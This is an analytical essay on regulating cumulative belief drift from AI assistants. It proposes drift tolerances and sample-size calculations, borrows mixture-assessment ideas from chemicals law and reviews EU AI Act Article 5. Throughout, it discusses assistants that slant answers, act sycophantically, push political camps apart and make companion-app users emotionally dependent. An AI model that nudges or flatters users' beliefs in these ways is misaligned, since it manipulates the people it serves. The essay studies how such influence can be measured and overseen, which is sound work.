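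When a question has a true answer, the limit on drift needn't be the same in both directions. For the belief that a well-tested vaccine is safe, the evaluator might allow only 0.02 SD of drift towards thinking it unsafe and set no limit in the other direction. For values, which have no true answer, equal limits on each side are easier to defend.

More drift can be acceptable when users consent to being influenced, as when someone asks for the best case for a policy. The limit should be strictest for drift that users neither asked for nor knew about. A looser limit might be justified if the developer tells users which way its assistant leans and lets them change that.

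Reversibility excuses an assistant's nudges less than it might seem to, because the nudges are frequent. The Commission's guidelines treat short-term, reversible effects as less serious "unless they occur frequently". Even if the effect of each nudge fades quickly, a user's beliefs stay displaced for as long as the nudges continue.

An average can also hide the people most affected. If the heaviest 5% of users drift by 0.20 SD and nobody else moves, the average is only 0.01 SD and the product passes. The pesticide provisions of the U.S. Code address this problem by requiring a separate published finding on infants and children. An AI evaluator could require a product to pass separately for teenagers, very heavy users and each political camp, since sycophancy can move two camps apart without changing the average. But if each of five groups has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent,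 a product with no drift passes all five only 33% of the time, so each test needs to be larger, and therefore more expensive, than it would be alone.

Population scale can tighten the tolerance further. On an evenly split question, a shift of 0.025 SD changes about one answer in 100. In a vote, that is enough to turn 50.4% to 49.6% into a defeat, because every vote that changes sides counts twice in the margin. The evaluator can work backwards from the largest acceptable shift:

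tolerance in SD = acceptable shift in percentage points ÷ (40 × share of voters who use the assistant)

If the limit is a quarter of a percentage point and 40% of voters use the assistant, the tolerance is about 0.016 SD. An evaluator would need about 70,000 people per group to show that a neutral assistant stayed within it, or 25,000 with a baseline survey. A large developer with a holdout group could do that, but hardly anyone else could. The formula is cautious because it assumes that people who change their opinion on the question also change their vote, and many voters will dislike a candidate's tax policy but still vote for him.

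These considerations will usually produce several tolerances for one product. The evaluator should publish them before seeing the results, because a limit of 0.05 will seem reasonable to anyone who has already seen an interval ending at 0.047. Each tolerance should apply to the total drift since a fixed reference version, not to the drift in each release.

### When a little is a lot

In the best-known defence of small effects, *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), Robert Abelson calculated that differences in batting skill explain only about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. Skill still matters because players bat hundreds of times. If the average player gets a hit 27% of the time and skill varies with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, skill explains about 61% of the variation in players' averages over 500 turns.

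*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) argues more generally that a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a difference of about 0.10 SD between two equal-sized groups, is very small for explaining a single event but could matter before long. An assistant's lean is present in every answer, as a batter's skill is in every at-bat, however little it affects any one of them.

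But hits stay on the scoreboard, whereas changes of opinion fade, so Abelson's arithmetic carries over to beliefs only as far as retention allows.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) object to the habit of assuming that small effects add up. In *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, they warn that psychologists who once dismissed small effects too readily may now accept all of them as potentially important. Real-world processes can amplify an effect or counteract it, and usually several processes are doing both at once. Anvari and colleagues ask researchers who call a small effect important to give reasoning that others can check. For an assistant, that means measuring how much of a nudge's effect lasts, whether later nudges have less effect, and how often people encounter the subject.

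The objection has less force against the argument from population scale, which doesn't require effects to build up over time. A shift of 0.025 SD on the day of a close vote matters whether it took a year or an afternoon. Even then, a rival campaign may notice the shift and respond, or another assistant may nudge users the other way. The small-effects argument is therefore a good reason to measure the total effect rather than assume it.

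### Sharing one limit among many sources

A single company can compare the total drift it causes with the tolerance. The problem is harder when a user talks to five AI systems that are each within the tolerance but together exceed it. Toxicologists have two related methods for this kind of problem.

American pesticide regulators call the total exposure they consider safe the *risk cup*. Each use of a pesticide fills part of the cup, and when it is full, a new use has to wait until someone gives up an old one. This means keeping the hazard index at or below 1.

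The European proposal is a *mixture assessment factor*, or mixture allocation factor. Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025) explain how it would work under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, in *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*. Regulators would divide the usual limit for each chemical by a fixed number. If a mixture has five chemicals and each may fill at most a fifth of the cup, the cup can't overflow. Most chemicals use much less than their share, so a factor smaller than the number of chemicals can be enough. Producers whose chemicals are already below the reduced limit wouldn't have to do anything.

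This approach doesn't require knowing what is in the mixture, which matters because, according to Backhaus and colleagues, unidentified chemicals may cause more than 90% of the toxic effects that researchers observe in samples of water, blood and tissue. However, nobody knows the right number to use. Proposals range from 5 to 100, and Backhaus and colleagues suggest starting at 5.

Suppose the tolerance for a fall in trust is 0.05 SD, the effects add up, and five companies' products reach the same user. The table counts each product's effect against that tolerance in the order in which the products came to market.

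| Source | Drift it causes (SD) | Allowed by a first-come cup | Allowed with a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Companion app | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Search summaries | 0.015 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Email assistant | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| AI-ranked feed | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.037 |

If each company is allowed the full 0.05, all five pass, but the user still drifts by 0.060. Sharing a single limit of 0.05 on a first-come basis keeps the total within it, but shuts out the search summaries even though the chatbot adds more drift. With a factor of 5, the three largest contributors have to make cuts and the other two don't. That is stricter than necessary here, because a factor of 3.5 would bring the total to just under 0.05.

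The factor is fairer than the cup, but several things make it harder to use on beliefs than on chemicals. One is that small drifts are hard to measure. To show that a harmless product causes less than 0.010 SD of drift, a company would need about 171,000 people in each group, or 62,000 with a baseline survey. With a factor of 100, the limit would be 0.0005 SD and the baseline design would need nearly 25 million people per group. Many companion apps don't have that many users, so their companies would have to estimate drift from short experiments and exposure counts, and rely on the assumptions that involves.

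Direction is another difficulty, because one assistant may raise trust while another lowers it. If these effects could offset each other, each company's compliance would depend on its rival's slant. If the rival fixed its product, the other company would exceed the limit without having changed anything. Setting a separate limit for each direction avoids this. Neither method accounts for interactions. Assistants A and B from the earlier example have effects of 0.10 SD each but 0.30 SD together, so the sum of their separate effects would meet a shared limit of 0.25 SD even though their actual combined effect exceeds it.

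The proposal has also stalled politically. Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and more than 250 scientists supported it, but on 27 April 2026 the EU's environment commissioner announced that the planned revision of REACH would not go ahead (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). The Council of the EU's background note *REACH Regulation* (2026) cites the industry's rising costs and its need for stable rules. In August, the Commission's environment department drew attention to the mixture factor again in *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026), but expected no major changes soon. According to Lorusso's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026), EU law still didn't require the factor in September, although the Commission could yet introduce it by amending the law's technical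 annexes.

### Who pays when everyone is below the limit?

Backhaus and colleagues ask whether responsibility for a chemical mixture should fall on the manufacturer, who often doesn't know what else people are exposed to, or on the regulator, who may lack the resources. Current law requires each company to ensure only that its own chemical is safe, so nobody is responsible for the combined effect.

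For AI, it would make sense to split the job. A developer can measure and reduce its own product's contribution. Only someone with access to people who use many products can measure the total, for example by asking a random group to give up all AI assistants for a while. A regulator could commission that study and charge the developers for it. If the total exceeded the tolerance, the companies above their share (in the table, the makers of the chatbot, the companion app and the search summaries) would pay for their own repairs.

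Compensating users is much harder. A trial can show that a group drifted by 0.060 SD on average, but not that a particular woman would have trusted her sister without the assistants. She would also have to identify a loss, and a slightly lower opinion of other people isn't obviously one. The Commission's guidelines leave such claims to existing European and national liability law. Until somebody sets a shared limit, users will bear the harm from drift that no company caused alone.

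### What EU law says about accumulated harm

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the problem in Article 5, which bans certain practices outright. Its first ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market or into service, or someone uses it.
2. The system employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
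4. The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Recital 29* page reproduces the passage on manipulation from the Act's preamble, which helps with interpretation. The passage covers "harms that may be accumulated over time" and doesn't require intent to cause harm. The Commission also acknowledges in its guidelines that psychological harm can build up unnoticed, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent on it.

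This allows harm to be counted cumulatively, but it is less clear that influence can be. The guidelines require a substantial impact on behaviour "rather than a minor influence", and they exclude lawful persuasion. They also call for authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. An assistant that puts one side's arguments first in 65 accurate answers a year would probably not meet the second and third conditions, even if the total drift were large. A regulator might argue that the distortion should be judged over the whole year. Nothing in the guidelines clearly forbids that, and they recognise that a combination of techniques can have a compound effect. But each technique would still have to be manipulative or deceptive, and an unplanned lean is hard to describe as either.

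Article 5's second ban, unlike its first, doesn't require a technique. It covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it could apply to an assistant that gradually changes teenagers' behaviour by exploiting their immaturity. It still requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It doesn't cover people whose only vulnerability is loneliness, although they may be among the users most exposed to a companion app.

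Both bans were in force in late 2026. An amendment published in July added two more, which apply from 2 December, but these concern sexual and intimate material, not influence on beliefs. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* confirms that the older bans continue to apply. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

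The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) is closer to the subject but voluntary. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories have to assess for their most advanced models. This risk includes strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour across large populations, especially through extended conversations and influence that people can't easily detect. An evaluator could cite the code to justify a long trial. However, "strategic" describes using a model for propaganda better than it describes a lean that nobody planned.

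In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), Sweden's National Board of Trade argues that the gap in oversight comes from how regulators' responsibilities are divided. It describes "cumulative collective societal risks", which arise when lawful and individually minor design choices influence millions of people over time. Market surveillance authorities handle products and platform regulators handle services, but societal risks have "no single regulatory owner". The Board also finds that the Digital Services Act has no enforceable threshold at which lawful but cumulative influence triggers action.

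Its diagnosis is better than its evidence. The field experiments it cites tested Facebook's feeds and messages rather than AI assistants. It also assumes that language models give broadly similar answers to everyone, which the experiments on memory and sycophancy contradict. It presents REACH as an example of how chemicals law came to address exposure to many substances at once, but substances are still assessed mainly one at a time under REACH. Two weeks after the Board's report came out, the Commission abandoned the revision that might have changed this.

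The Board wants regulators to treat behavioural influence as a core systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, clarify the bans in Article 5, and get better access to data. It doesn't propose a new law, and it says any new measure should rest on an assessment showing that its effects can be monitored, measured and verified. For drift in beliefs, that would require stating how much is acceptable and running a trial large enough to test whether drift stays within that limit. EU law currently provides neither the limit nor the trial, which leaves developers to choose their own limits.
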